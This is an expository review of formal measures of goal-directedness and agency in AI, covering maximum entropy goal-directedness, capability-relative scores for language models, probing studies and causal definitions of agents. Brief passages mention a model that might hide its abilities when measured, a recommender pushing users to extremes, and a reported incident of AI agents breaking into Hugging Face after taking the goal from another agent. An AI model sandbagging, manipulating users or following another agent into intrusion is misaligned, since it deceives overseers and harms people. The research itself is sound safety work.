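### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, developed Dennett's idea into a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). In their example, a mouse is in the middle of a small grid, and cheese is equally likely to be to its left or right. The mouse observes where the cheese is and moves left or right. The causal model has three variables: the position of the cheese, the mouse's move, and whether the mouse gets the cheese.

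The calculation has four steps.

1. Choose a candidate utility function, such as 1 for getting the cheese and 0 for missing it.
2. For each average utility that some policy could achieve, find the most random policy that achieves it. For an average of 0.75, this policy goes to the cheese 75% of the time, wherever the cheese is. Together these are the *maximum entropy policies*.
3. Find the maximum entropy policy that best predicts what the mouse does.
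4. Subtract the accuracy of a guess that gives every move the same probability.

The second step covers every level of competence, so an agent can count as goal-directed without being good at reaching its goal. Choosing the most random policy at each level avoids assuming anything about the agent beyond how well it does.

Let π be the agent's actual policy, and let π′ range over the maximum entropy policies for the utility function U. Then

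MEG_U(π) = max over π′ of E_π[ Σ ( log π′(d | o) − log(1/n) ) ].

The sum runs over the agent's decisions. For each decision, d is the action taken, o is what the agent observes beforehand, and n is the number of available actions. E_π is the average over the situations the agent's own policy leads to.

Suppose the mouse goes to the cheese with probability p, and the predicting policy does so with probability q. With base-2 logarithms the expression becomes

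p log₂ q + (1 − p) log₂(1 − q) + 1,

which is largest when q = p. A mouse that always takes the cheese scores 1 bit. One that takes it 75% of the time scores 0.75 × (−0.415) + 0.25 × (−2) + 1, or about 0.19 bits, and one that moves at random scores 0. MacDermott and colleagues use natural logarithms. Their own example is a mouse that takes the cheese 80% of the time, and it scores 0.19 in their units, which is 0.28 bits.

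The bits measure evidence. Each move by the mouse that always takes the cheese doubles the odds that it is following the goal rather than moving at random, so ten such moves give 10 bits. Long tasks therefore allow higher scores than short ones, which makes it risky to compare scores between tasks of different lengths.

When an agent makes many decisions in a fully observable environment, the maximum entropy policies differ only in a single number, β. At β = 0 the policy is random. As β grows, the policy chooses the most valuable actions more reliably, and when β is negative it favours the worst ones. An algorithm adjusts β until the predicted policy earns the same average utility as the real agent.

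Often nobody knows what the utility function might be. MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a content recommender suspected of influencing users' preferences in an unknown direction. When the utility function is unknown, the measure is the highest score that any function in a chosen class achieves. For larger problems, a neural network represents the utility function, and the algorithm adjusts the network along with β.

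The measure becomes trivial again if the utility function may depend on the agent's own actions, because every deterministic policy, including the brick's, then gets the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by scoring only the effects of the actions. They acknowledge that the result depends heavily on which effects the observer picks, and that scoring a language model on the text it outputs would reveal little, because the text is its action.

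### What the proofs and experiments support

MacDermott and colleagues prove that MEG has three properties they had wanted.

- Adding a constant to a utility function, or multiplying it by any number except zero, doesn't change the score.
- The score is zero for random behaviour, and reaches its maximum when the agent follows the only optimal policy.
- The score is zero if the agent's decisions can't affect the utility.

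The first property repairs the kind of fault Wentworth found in Shimi's formula. An older method of inferring goals from behaviour, which fixes β at 1, has a similar fault. If the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1, that method predicts that the mouse will take the cheese 88% of the time. Doubling both numbers changes no preference, but it raises the prediction to 98%. MEG finds a β half as large, so its score stays the same.

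Another theorem is that if the agent's decisions affect a later outcome only through an earlier one, the agent scores at least as high for the earlier outcome as for the later one. An agent that pursues a goal for next week must therefore also look goal-directed about tomorrow, so an observer can find evidence without waiting a week. This result goes beyond the intuitions that the definition started from, which counts in the definition's favour under Carnap's criterion of fruitfulness.

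The three properties don't single out MEG the way Shannon's requirements single out entropy, because the square of the score also has all three. MEG is better motivated than Shimi's numbers, but someone who applies Wentworth's objection strictly could still ask for a theorem that rules out the alternatives.

The first property also means that multiplying a utility function by −1 leaves the score unchanged, so, oddly, a mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores 1 bit for the goal of getting it. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that MEG measures how unlikely the performance is to be an accident. They also offer a version that gives a negative score to anything that does worse than random.

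The experiments used CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid in which wind sometimes blows the agent towards a cliff. In the first experiment, the agent moved at random on some fraction of steps and took the best action on the rest. As that fraction rose from 10% to 90%, the agent's goal-directedness score for the environment's own reward fell from 2.4 to almost 0, and its score for the best utility function the algorithm could find fell from 26.1 to 0.09.

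The second experiment made the goal easier by enlarging it from one square to four. The agent always behaved optimally, but its score for the environment's reward fell from 37.8 with one square to 16.8 with three, then rose slightly to 18.9 with four. An easy goal lowers the score because random behaviour would often achieve it too. If one door in ten leads to cheese, a mouse that always finds it scores log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits. If nine of the ten doors do, a mouse that picks among those nine at random scores 0.15 bits. When the algorithm could choose the utility function, the scores in CliffWorld stayed between 32 and 36. The agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal than the environment's reward predicted its path well.

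With a one-square goal, the utility function the algorithm found scored 34.3, less than the 37.8 for the true reward. In principle, a search over utility functions should do at least as well as the true reward, but this search can get stuck, so its score is only a lower bound. A low score could therefore be falsely reassuring, because the algorithm may have missed the goal.

The other is the large gap between the scores of an optimal agent (37.8) and an agent that moves at random a tenth of the time (2.4). This is probably because maximum entropy policies make serious mistakes much less often than minor ones, whereas an agent moving at random is as likely to step towards the cliff as in any other direction. Most people would still call an agent that makes nine good moves in ten strongly goal-directed, so the score seems to match the ordinary meaning of the term poorly here.

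### The objections of 2025

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that attempts to measure goal-directedness, including MEG, can't measure anything objective. In their first example, they remove the cheese. Every strategy is then equally good, so wandering can't be distinguished from seeking cheese, and any agent seems to be directed towards anything it can't influence.

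This objection is fair against the informal idea that an agent has a goal if its behaviour is what the goal predicts, but it doesn't work against the formula. With no cheese, every policy has the same average utility, and the most random policy with that average moves left or right with equal probability. That policy predicts no better than the uniform guess, so every mouse scores zero. Rajcic and Søgaard reply in a footnote that all behaviours are then *equally* goal-directed towards the cheese. This is true, but a score of zero means that the goal doesn't help to predict any of them.

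Their second example replaces the mouse with a stone, which can't move. They concede that MacDermott and colleagues' third property may deal with this. The stone does score zero if the model gives it only one option, but the score can be wrong if the observer lists options that the stone doesn't have. Suppose the model includes three options, moving towards the cheese, moving away and staying put, and the stone always stays put. Cheese-avoiding behaviour predicts staying half the time, compared with a third for the uniform guess, so the stone scores log₂ 1.5, or 0.58 bits. This error comes from the causal model, and the formula has no check for it.

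In the third example a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes. Rajcic and Søgaard say the verdict depends on how one models the case, because the two moves could lead to different states with the same utility. In such a model, the theorem about decisions that can't affect the utility doesn't quite apply, because the decision is linked to the utility through those states. But the argument behind the theorem still works. All policies have the same average utility, so the score is again zero. The score changes only if the observer asks a different question, such as whether the mouse wants to fall in from the left.

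Rajcic and Søgaard's objection about *granularity* is stronger. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or relief from hunger, and a tennis player may want to win or to win by a certain margin. If two goals lead to the same actions in every observed situation, no measure of behaviour can distinguish them. This applies to Shimi's numbers as much as to MEG. The best reply is to change the situation, for example by offering a different kind of cheese, but each such test separates only some of the goals. MEG can also give a high score without settling which of the remaining goals is the right one, and someone worried about what an AI system will do next needs to know that.

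They add that words for goals are vague. For example, it isn't clear whether cream cheese would satisfy the goal of obtaining cheese, or whether a legal right to some cheese counts as obtaining it. Whoever writes the utility function has to settle such questions before anyone can compute a score. This makes MEG laborious to use outside toy examples, but it is an odd complaint to make against MEG in particular, since any explication requires such decisions.

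Another example has two mice that move at the same time, each responding to the other's decision. The arrows in the causal model then form a loop, which the formula doesn't allow. Game theory offers ways to analyse such cases, but the calculations grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions. Dividing time into steps often removes the loop, because each mouse then responds to the other's previous move. One can then score one mouse while treating the other's way of responding as part of the environment. This works less well when both keep changing how they respond. The difficulty of scoring agents that respond to each other seems to be the most serious practical limit that Rajcic and Søgaard identify, because AI agents increasingly deal with one another.

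They also criticize attempts to find goals inside a system. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks on one of two sorting tasks, then trained a classifier to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They conclude that goals leave no single recognizable trace, because networks can pursue the same goal in many ways. The result doesn't affect MEG, which uses only behaviour. It is also a harsh test of the internal approach, because raw weights are much harder to read than *activations*, the values a network computes while working, which researchers usually examine instead.

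Their main conclusion rests on Dennett's view that attributing a goal is justified whenever it predicts behaviour well. If so, several attributions can be equally good, and a score describes how a system relates to the observer's model, not a property of the system itself. MacDermott and colleagues say something close to this when they describe MEG as a measure of the evidence that a set of variables provides, and warn that a low score doesn't prove that goals are absent. But although the score depends on the chosen variables, available actions and class of utility functions, two observers who make the same choices will get the same score.

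Rajcic and Søgaard would prefer to watch how agents behave in realistic simulations with other agents. They also say they are open to using the existing measures as practical tools, as long as users state their assumptions and keep to suitable settings. The disagreement is therefore smaller than their title suggests.

### Trying as hard as one can

Tom Everitt, one of MEG's authors, had by then helped to write a quite different definition. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, object that earlier measures, including MEG, confuse goal-directedness with ability. A system may fail at a task because it can't do it or because it doesn't make the effort. They define goal-directedness as

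GD = (actual performance − random performance) / (best performance within the agent's capabilities − random performance).

If random behaviour earns 2 points, and the agent could earn 10 by fully using its capabilities but earns 7, then GD = (7 − 2)/(10 − 2) = 0.625. The score doesn't depend on whether a more capable agent could earn 20. A score of 1 means that the agent fully uses its capabilities, and a score above 1 means that the evaluators underestimated those capabilities.

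The definition leaves open what counts as "within the agent's capabilities", which could make it trivial. If an agent is capable only of what it actually does, every agent that beats random behaviour scores 1. For the stone, which can't do better than random, the formula gives 0/0.

Everitt and colleagues fix the choice by testing a model on the separate parts of a task. In one of their tasks, a language model is given three to five blocks and has to build the highest tower it can from two of them. It can measure each block as often as it likes, but every measurement has a typical error of about 10%. In a separate test, the model only has to estimate the height of one block. They then simulate a builder that makes errors of the size seen in that test and always picks the two blocks with the highest estimates. The simulated towers show how well the model could have done.

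In another task, the model gets the heights in advance and must divide the blocks into two towers that are as equal as possible. In a third, it must also build the towers, although 20% of its actions go wrong at random and irrelevant passages from Wikipedia sometimes interrupt it. The last task combines all of this with measuring the heights. In March and April 2025, Everitt and colleagues ran eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, all now several generations old, 30 times for each task and number of blocks.

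Most of the models did not fully use their capabilities, especially when they had to gather information. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, but then built a poor tower without doing so. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full scores.

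The results support the distinction between effort and ability. No model did perfectly on the full building task, yet those same two models scored very high for goal-directedness because they built about as well as they did in the separate building test. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were almost perfect in the separate test but did no better than the others on the full task, so they scored lower. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. Except for the Gemini models, the order was also similar in a test of whether a model kept rebuilding a tower that fell down. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped a little, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made it do worse.

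One counterexample to the definition is a model that measures every block only once in both settings. It would make the same errors in both, so it would score 1 despite its carelessness. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the definition assumes models use their abilities more fully on small tasks than on large ones. Their results suggest this held for the models they tested, but it may not hold for a model that can detect when someone is measuring its abilities and has a reason to hide them.

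The score also measures goal-directedness only toward the goal in the prompt. A model that takes few measurements might be making little effort, or it might be pursuing a different goal learned in training, such as keeping its output short.

### Acting on a mistaken map

An agent with a clear goal and a wrong idea of its surroundings can also look aimless. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tried to distinguish such an agent from an aimless one by examining its activations as well as its behaviour. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model whose internals researchers can inspect, to move towards a goal on fully visible grids ranging from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares.

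The model's share of optimal moves fell from 97.3% on the smallest grids to 78.7% on the largest, and from 100% in open grids to 66.6% in mazes. Rotating or mirroring a grid made no significant difference, as would be expected if the model was responding to the task rather than to incidental details. The model succeeded every time it needed a key to open a door, but when the key was useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned in training to associate keys with progress in games.

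They then trained *probes*, small classifiers that predict some fact from a network's activations. The probes classified each square as the agent, the goal, a wall or open space. On 11 by 11 grids, a probe with a hidden layer classified 75.7% of the squares correctly, compared with 39.1% for a simpler linear probe. The decoded maps placed the agent and the goal close to their true positions, within two squares on average even on the largest grids, but often missed the walls.

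On the decoded map, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal, and so were about 57.9% of the moves that were mistakes in the real grid. Arghal and colleagues take this to mean that many of the failures came from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

That conclusion is plausible but needs some caution. In an open grid, two of the four possible moves often lead closer to the goal, so some mistakes would match a wrong map by luck. The model's moves also fitted the real grid slightly better than the decoded map, which is odd if the map shows what the model believes. Arghal and colleagues attribute this to reducing a blurry map to the single most likely position for the agent and for the goal. When they allowed several candidate positions, the decoded maps accounted for more moves than the real grid did. But with more candidate positions, more moves count as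 optimal for at least one of them. With enough candidates, the trivialization problem returns, because the agent's beliefs can be chosen to fit its behaviour, as its utility function could be before.

Further probes tested whether the model's plans could be read. A probe identified the model's next move 41.5% of the time before the model had reasoned about it and 66.5% of the time afterwards, compared with 25% for a random guess. Over the same period, accuracy in reading the map fell from 75% to 60%. Before the reasoning, a probe also predicted all of the next five moves correctly 7.3% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for guessing.

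A probe can find information that the network never uses. To check for this, Arghal and colleagues replaced some activations with those from a grid where the agent or the goal was somewhere else. The model's choices changed only when they replaced activations in all layers at once, either at the positions describing the grid or just before the answer. Replacing them in a single layer, where the probes had read the map, had no effect. The evidence that the model acts on the decoded map is therefore weak, but the experiment is a more informative test of the internal approach than the attempt to read goals from raw weights.

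### One concept or several

Returning to the mouse shows how far these definitions differ. Suppose the cheese is worth 1, so that random movement earns 0.5 on average.

| Mouse | MEG for the cheese | Capability-relative score |
|---|---|---|
| Always takes the cheese | 1 bit | 1 |
| Knows where the cheese is but takes it only 75% of the time | 0.19 bits | 0.5 |
| Always follows its nose, which is right 75% of the time | 0.19 bits, or 1 bit if the model includes what it smells | 1 |
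| Knows where the cheese is and always avoids it | 1 bit | −1 |
| Knows where the cheese is but moves at random | 0 bits | 0 |

Everitt and colleagues' objection to MEG is only partly right, as the mouse with the poor nose shows. If the observer's causal model includes the smell, the mouse does the best it can with what it knows, and MEG gives it the maximum score. Changing the model in this way doesn't help when an agent has all the information but can't work out what to do with it. Better modelling also won't remove the disagreement about the mouse that avoids the cheese, because MEG measures whether a goal explains the behaviour, while Everitt and colleagues' definition measures whether the agent is doing its best to achieve the goal.

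Other writers also divide the concept. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* distinguishes behaving as if one had a goal from having an internal mechanism that represents one, and notes that one can occur without the other. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of criteria and benchmarks, lists five components of goal-directed behaviour: intentionality, goal complexity, goal execution, resilience and adaptation. Everitt and colleagues have some evidence for a single trait, since models ranked in roughly the same order across their tasks. But all the tasks involved stacking blocks and used variations of one definition, and they would like to see hundreds of tasks in dozens of domains. A stronger test would also check whether MEG, the capability-relative score and measures based on activations rank the same systems in the same order.

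MEG does fairly well on the test of later use if citations count. It appeared at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists it among formal measures of consistency in pursuing objectives. But when Everitt and colleagues, and later Arghal and colleagues, studied language models, both groups compared performance with what an ideal agent would have done and did not compute MEG. So far, MEG has mainly influenced how researchers frame the problem. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, September 2026), a survey written to recruit mathematicians, still describes precise definitions of "goal" and "belief" as something the field needs.

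Levine also gives an example of why one score may not be enough. In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Levine, hundreds of them had adopted that goal from another AI agent, not from a human. The capability-relative score can't detect such a goal because it measures effort only towards the goal the evaluators set. MacDermott and colleagues designed MEG with an unknown utility function to look for goals that nobody has specified, but they tested it only on a grid of 40 squares.

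## Agency as adapting when actions have different effects

MEG depends only on what a system does in the situations its own behaviour leads to. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that a goal may predict behaviour there by coincidence and fail to predict it elsewhere. They suggest that an observer might separate real goals from coincidental ones by changing the environment and watching how the system responds. Two of them had already worked on *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), which uses this idea to define an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently.

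A firm that sets its price to maximize profit is an agent by this definition, because it would charge a different price if it learned that its customers had become more price-sensitive. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it wouldn't grow if the pipe were wider.

### Turning rules into variables

Kenton and colleagues illustrate the formal version with a mouse on ice. The mouse starts in the middle of three squares and chooses left or right (D). It ends up in one of the outer squares (X) and either gets the cheese or doesn't (U). It moves in the direction it chose with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9. The ordinary causal diagram is D → X → U.

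Kenton and colleagues take an ordinary causal model and add a variable for each rule that connects its variables. They call these *mechanism variables*. Here M_D is the mouse's policy, M_X is the slipperiness, p, and M_U is where the cheese tends to be, q. The original three are *object-level* variables.

This allows two kinds of intervention. An experimenter can lift the mouse into the right-hand square on a single trial, which changes X and gives the mouse no chance to adapt. The experimenter can also change p or q for a long series of trials, which changes a mechanism and lets the mouse learn about the change and adopt a new policy.

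The procedure for finding agents then has four steps.

1. *Look for arrows between mechanisms.* The experimenter changes one mechanism, holds the others fixed, and checks whether the mouse's policy responds. At first, going right wins the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and going left wins it with probability 0.30, so the mouse goes right. Changing q to 0.1 swaps the two figures and the mouse switches to the left, which gives an arrow from M_U to M_D. Changing p to 0.25 while q stays at 0.9 has the same effect and gives an arrow from M_X to M_D.
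2. *Check what the mouse values for its own sake.* The experimenter makes the cheese turn up at random, wherever the mouse lands. The mouse then stops responding to changes in p, so it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese. The cheese has no further effects in the model to cut off, so the response to q passes this check.
3. *Check that the mouse responds because of what its choice does.* The experimenter makes the mouse land in a random square whatever it chooses. The mouse then has no reason to respond to q, and it stops. A lamp wired to show where the cheese usually is would also respond to q, but it would go on doing so after losing all its effects, so it fails this check.
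4. *Label the variables.* An arrow that passes both checks is *terminal*. A terminal arrow runs from the mechanism of a utility to the mechanism of a decision. The only one here runs from M_U to M_D, so U is a utility, D is a decision, and X is neither.

Decisions and utilities linked by terminal arrows belong to the same agent. If a model has no terminal arrows, it contains no agents.

The experimenter has to try large enough changes. If q falls only to 0.6, going right is still better, by 0.55 to 0.45, so the policy stays the same and the experiment can't distinguish the mouse from a rock.

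Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure recovers the correct labels under five assumptions, including that every agent always chooses its best policy. The proof starts with a system whose decisions and utilities are given and shows that the experiments reveal them. It therefore covers only ideal agents, and it can't show that a "decision" in this sense is what people mean by agency. That depends on how the definition classifies particular things.

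### Thermostats and frozen networks

| System | Change in what its output does | Does the system adapt? | Does it adapt together with the process that made it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock blocking a pipe by chance | The pipe is wider | No | No |
| Thermostat | The "heater" now cools the room | No | Yes; its designers would have built it differently |
| Trained network, training finished | Its actions have new effects | Usually not | Yes; training would have produced another policy |
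| Person | Someone explains the change | Yes | Yes |

A thermostat follows the same policy (heat when the room is below 19 degrees) whatever effect its heater has. It will run a weak heater for longer, which seems like adapting, but if the heater starts to cool the room, the thermostat keeps switching it on and makes the room colder.

The last column gives a clear answer to some of the older puzzles. Daniel Filan's liver would do the same work even if that work lowered his income, so it isn't an agent that aims at his income. Evolution would have produced a different liver if the organ's work had affected survival differently, so the liver and evolution together count as an agent that aims at survival. Tom Everitt, one of the paper's authors, applied this reasoning to a spinal reflex. He hoped to develop a notion of "proper agents", which adapt by themselves rather than merely inheriting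 their agency from whatever made them.

The definition departs furthest from ordinary judgement when applied to trained networks. It implies that a program that beats every human at Go is generally not an agent once its training has stopped, although the training process is. Kenton and colleagues accept this and call it an important insight that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. That is reasonable for their purpose, which is to predict what incentives a training method will produce. But a company that wants to know whether a deployed system is pursuing something needs a verdict on the system itself.

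The verdict is harder to apply to language models. Suppose a command that used to save a file now deletes it. A model with fixed weights may read an error message and use another command. Its complete rule for turning text into actions hasn't changed, but its behaviour has adapted to a change in what its actions do. Whether this counts as agency depends on whether the observer treats the error message as something the model sees within one episode or as experience from an earlier one.

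### Diagrams that had been drawn wrongly

Kenton and colleagues mainly wanted to correct mistakes in *causal influence diagrams*, which are causal diagrams with some variables labelled as decisions and utilities. Researchers use these diagrams to work out what an AI system has an incentive to control. They usually assume the labels, and a wrong label can make a dangerous design look safe.

One example corrects earlier work by Everitt himself. A content recommendation system may push users towards extreme opinions because users with such opinions click more predictably. In 2021 Everitt and others proposed rewarding the system for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's *original* opinions. In their diagram, the user's later opinions had no effect on the reward, so they concluded that the system had no incentive to influence those opinions.

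The diagram with mechanisms shows a gap in this argument. In practice, engineers often build such a model from records of past clicks. If angry posts make people angrier and angry people click more, the records will reflect this, and the predictions will favour angry posts. The way people react to content then affects how the reward works, which affects the system's policy. So the system adapts to how it influences people, which the proposal was meant to prevent. Everitt and his co-authors probably had in mind a different way of building the model, but their diagram was the same for both. Kenton and colleagues conclude that this kind of analysis is reliable only if no mechanism responds to another, except the mechanisms for decisions.

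Another example comes from an objection that Paul Christiano made privately in 2019. In an *actor-critic* system, one part (the critic) predicts how much reward each action will bring, and another (the actor) takes the action with the best prediction. The procedure identifies both as agents, because the actor's policy also responds to a change in what it is rewarded for, which is taking the action with the best prediction. Treating the critic as the only agent and the actor as a mere mechanism seems natural, but the resulting diagram wrongly implies that the system isn't trying to influence its reward.

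This explains the mistake but doesn't fully repair the analysis. The existing method for working out incentives covers one agent at a time, and nobody had yet developed one for diagrams with two agents. Kenton and colleagues get the expected answer from a coarser diagram that treats the actor and critic as a single agent.

They also report cases where their procedure makes mistakes. If a person and a robot assistant share the same utility, the procedure merges them into one agent. It also misses an agent that achieves its goal only by changing another agent's policy, for example by making a threat. The second mistake is more worrying because the procedure might also miss an AI system that got its way by changing how people behave.

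Many methods in machine learning assume that the mechanisms in a system don't respond to one another. The law relating altitude to temperature, for instance, is the same in every country. Kenton and colleagues point out that this assumption fails wherever there is an agent, because an agent's policy responds to the mechanisms that matter to it. This result goes beyond the examples that motivated the definition and affects a field with no special interest in defining agency, which Carnap would have counted as fruitfulness.

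### Who decides what a mechanism is?

The strongest counterexample came from MacDermott and colleagues, again including Everitt. In the mouse example used to illustrate MEG, the procedure finds an agent if the modeller labels some variables as mechanisms, but not if the modeller describes the same situation without those labels. The 2022 paper requires the distinction between mechanisms and object-level variables but doesn't define it, so the modeller is free to choose. This is the kind of free choice that leads to trivialization, though here it makes an agent disappear instead of making everything an agent.

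Ryan Carey, who had worked with Everitt on the 2021 diagrams, made a similar objection in a comment on the forum version of the paper, *Discovering Agents* (zac_kenton, 2022). Carey asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy, and doubted that such questions have objectively right answers. Carey thought the definition brought some conceptual clarity, but mostly about how hard it is to identify agents.

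Everitt replied that the labels can come from repetition. For example, if a program repeatedly chooses between slot machines, its choice in the second round depends on what it tried and won in the first. If the modeller leaves the first round's choice and winnings out of the diagram, the diagram shows the machines' odds directly affecting the program's second-round policy. The mechanisms are then whatever carries over from round to round, so nobody has to label them by hand.

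This is a good answer for slot machines and probably works for most training processes, but it is weaker for people. In a comment on the LessWrong copy of *Discovering Agents*, Roman Leventov objected that a reflective agent can change its policy during a round, after a single event, and that other agents may count on this. The distinction between what changes within a round and what changes only between rounds then no longer holds.

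Leventov also objected to the paper's references to "empirical data" and "real systems", given how hard such experiments would be. Kenton had estimated that the running time would grow with the square of the number of variables. That estimate counts the pairs of variables to compare, but the procedure may have to test each pair under every setting of the other variables. With 20 yes-or-no variables, that could mean 262,144 settings for each of 380 ordered pairs. Everitt answered that the experiment only has to be possible in principle, because its main value is to make informal arguments precise. This is a fair defence of a definition, and the recommender example supports it, since a thought experiment was enough to find the gap. It also means that citing the procedure as a working detector of agents would be a mistake.

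### Four choices behind every verdict

Even with the mechanisms settled, the modeller must choose which variables to include. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that "what is a decision or a utility node is frame-dependent". The variables in their example are a blueprint for a thermometer, the thermometer itself, and whether its readings are correct. In a model with all three, the blueprint is a decision and correctness is the utility. Leaving out only the blueprint makes the thermometer the decision, and leaving out only correctness makes it the utility.

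*Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, published in February 2025, extends this admission to agency in general. Its 16 authors, nearly all at Google DeepMind, include Jonathan Richens, who also co-wrote *Discovering Agents*. They argue that each of four properties earlier philosophers proposed as necessary for agency requires a prior choice.

- *Individuality.* An agent has a boundary that separates it from its surroundings. But when a person feels the way with a stick, the stick could belong to either side. For a neural network that learns by reward, the boundary could enclose all of its layers or only the last few.
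- *Source of action.* An agent starts its own actions, as a bird does when it flaps its wings and a wall doesn't when a wrecking ball knocks it over. Here the authors rely on *Discovering Agents*, where the answer depends on the chosen variables.
- *Goal pursuit.* Since even a brick's behaviour fits some goal, someone must choose a principle that separates meaningful goals from empty ones.
- *Adaptation.* Consider a fixed rule that gives a different output for each input. It is adaptive if any change in output counts, but not if adapting means changing the rule.

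Judging whether a system is an agent requires all four, and therefore all four choices, which together make up a *reference frame*. The argument about adaptation is especially relevant to Kenton and colleagues because it explains why their definition gives no settled answer about a language model with fixed weights. The argument about individuality is weaker, because choosing a boundary looks like choosing which object to ask about, which is necessary for any property, including weight. The authors anticipate this objection and say that their case doesn't depend on individuality alone.

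The paper describes its case as purely philosophical and leaves the formal definition of a frame and the proof to future work. The claims it defends are also narrower than its title. For source of action, it says *there are cases* in which two plausible sets of variables give opposite answers, and for adaptation it says this happens with *many* systems. Neither claim implies that every verdict depends on the frame. A healthy adult, for example, might count as an agent in every frame anyone would seriously propose. The paper calls the choice of frame arbitrary, but it shows only that someone has to make that choice. It does ask which principles for choosing a frame are defensible, and suggests that predictive power might be one.

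### Is agency like velocity?

In physics, velocity depends on the frame of reference. Someone who walks forward at 1 metre per second inside a train moving at 30 metres per second has a velocity of 1 relative to the carriage and 31 relative to the ground. The definition of velocity is incomplete until someone names the frame, but nobody concludes from this that velocity is an illusion or that its definition has failed.

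Physicists can accept frame-dependent velocities for two further reasons. They have a rule for converting a velocity in one frame to a velocity in another (here, add 30), and some facts are the same in every frame, such as whether two passengers bump into each other. If agency had a similar rule and similar facts, frame-dependence would complete the causal definition without harming it.

The thermometer example gives part of a conversion rule for predicting how labels move when a modeller leaves out a variable. If the omitted variable is a decision, its label passes to the variables it directly affects, and if it is a utility, its label passes to the variables that directly affect it.

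On the forum, Kenton expected that merging variables could change how many agents a model contains and which variables are decisions, but not whether it contains any agent. Kenton had no proof of this, and the paper includes a warning that the level of detail might affect whether the procedure finds an agent. Leaving variables out can certainly affect this. *Agency from a causal perspective*, by MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, gives the example of Mr Jones, who waters his lawn with a sprinkler. If the sprinkler breaks, he has no agency in a model that contains only the sprinkler and the grass, though he can still walk around his garden.

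The comparison with velocity holds only in part. Two observers who agree on the variables, and on how to measure and change each one, should get the same result about agency, just as two observers in the same carriage measure the same velocity. But velocity measured from the ground is as good as velocity measured from the carriage, whereas some frames for agency are plainly bad. A developer who wanted a reassuring result could model a trained network without its training, or without the variable it was trying to control. A reviewer should therefore ask for the frame as part of the definition, and for a reason to choose it based on the purpose of the analysis. Kenton and colleagues partly give such a reason when they say that the relevant notion of agency for detecting goal-directed behaviour often includes the creation process.

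### Later work by the same researchers

Mr Jones comes from a 2023 follow-up in which the group replaced its yes-or-no definition of agency with degrees of agency. Four of the eight dimensions in their account concern adaptation: how quickly a system adapts, how effectively, to how many changes in its environment, and to how many changes of goal. The others include the range of available actions and how consistently the system pursues its goal over time. A human is more agentic than a fish, and a fish more than a thermostat. AlphaGo pursues its goal more consistently than humans do but has far fewer kinds of action available.

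The revised definition agrees better with ordinary judgement but is less exact. It treats evolution, learning from experience and planning as ways of adapting at different speeds, so an observer no longer has to decide whether a reflex is an agent. The group hasn't yet combined the eight dimensions into one formula, which it lists as future work.

*Emergence of Agency from a Causal Perspective* (Ånestrand, 2024), a master's thesis that Everitt co-supervised, studies how goal-directed behaviour develops over time in systems that contain learning agents. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) uses diagrams with mechanism variables to study changes that some players know about and others don't. Kenton and colleagues took these diagrams from other work on games, so the paper's use of them supports the diagrams more than it supports the definition of an agent.

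### An adoption and a rejection

The clearest adoption by outsiders is in an IBM paper, *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025). The paper bases its definition of agency for current AI products on the informal sentence from *Discovering Agents*. A system has "functional agency" if it generates actions towards some objective, represents how actions relate to outcomes, and adapts when that relationship changes. A system can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree.

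They then classify five examples. The thermostat fails because it reacts to temperature but has no model of outcomes and doesn't adapt. A self-driving car models what steering and braking will do. A robotic gripper can update its own policy when one of its fingers becomes less responsive. A language model gets the lowest passing grade for its model of outcomes because it supposedly knows only correlations between prompts and responses. It also gets the lowest passing grade for adaptation because it adjusts to the conversation without changing its weights. Humans get the highest grade in every column.

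The adoption of the informal idea shows that people who build AI systems find it natural and that it classifies thermostats the way they want. It is not evidence for the formal procedure, which Miehling and colleagues don't use. They also change the definition by requiring the system to represent the effects of its actions, whereas Kenton and colleagues test only whether its policy responds when those effects change. The two groups disagree about language models, the most important current example. Miehling and colleagues count adjusting within a conversation as adaptation, so a model with fixed weights qualifies to some degree, while Kenton and colleagues say that a trained policy generally doesn't.

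Miehling and colleagues present their grades as judgements and report no experiments. An experiment would be easy to run on a language model with tools. A tester could change what a tool does, let the model see the results, and check whether it changes its plan. The result could contradict the low grade, so the experiment would test fit better than the table does.

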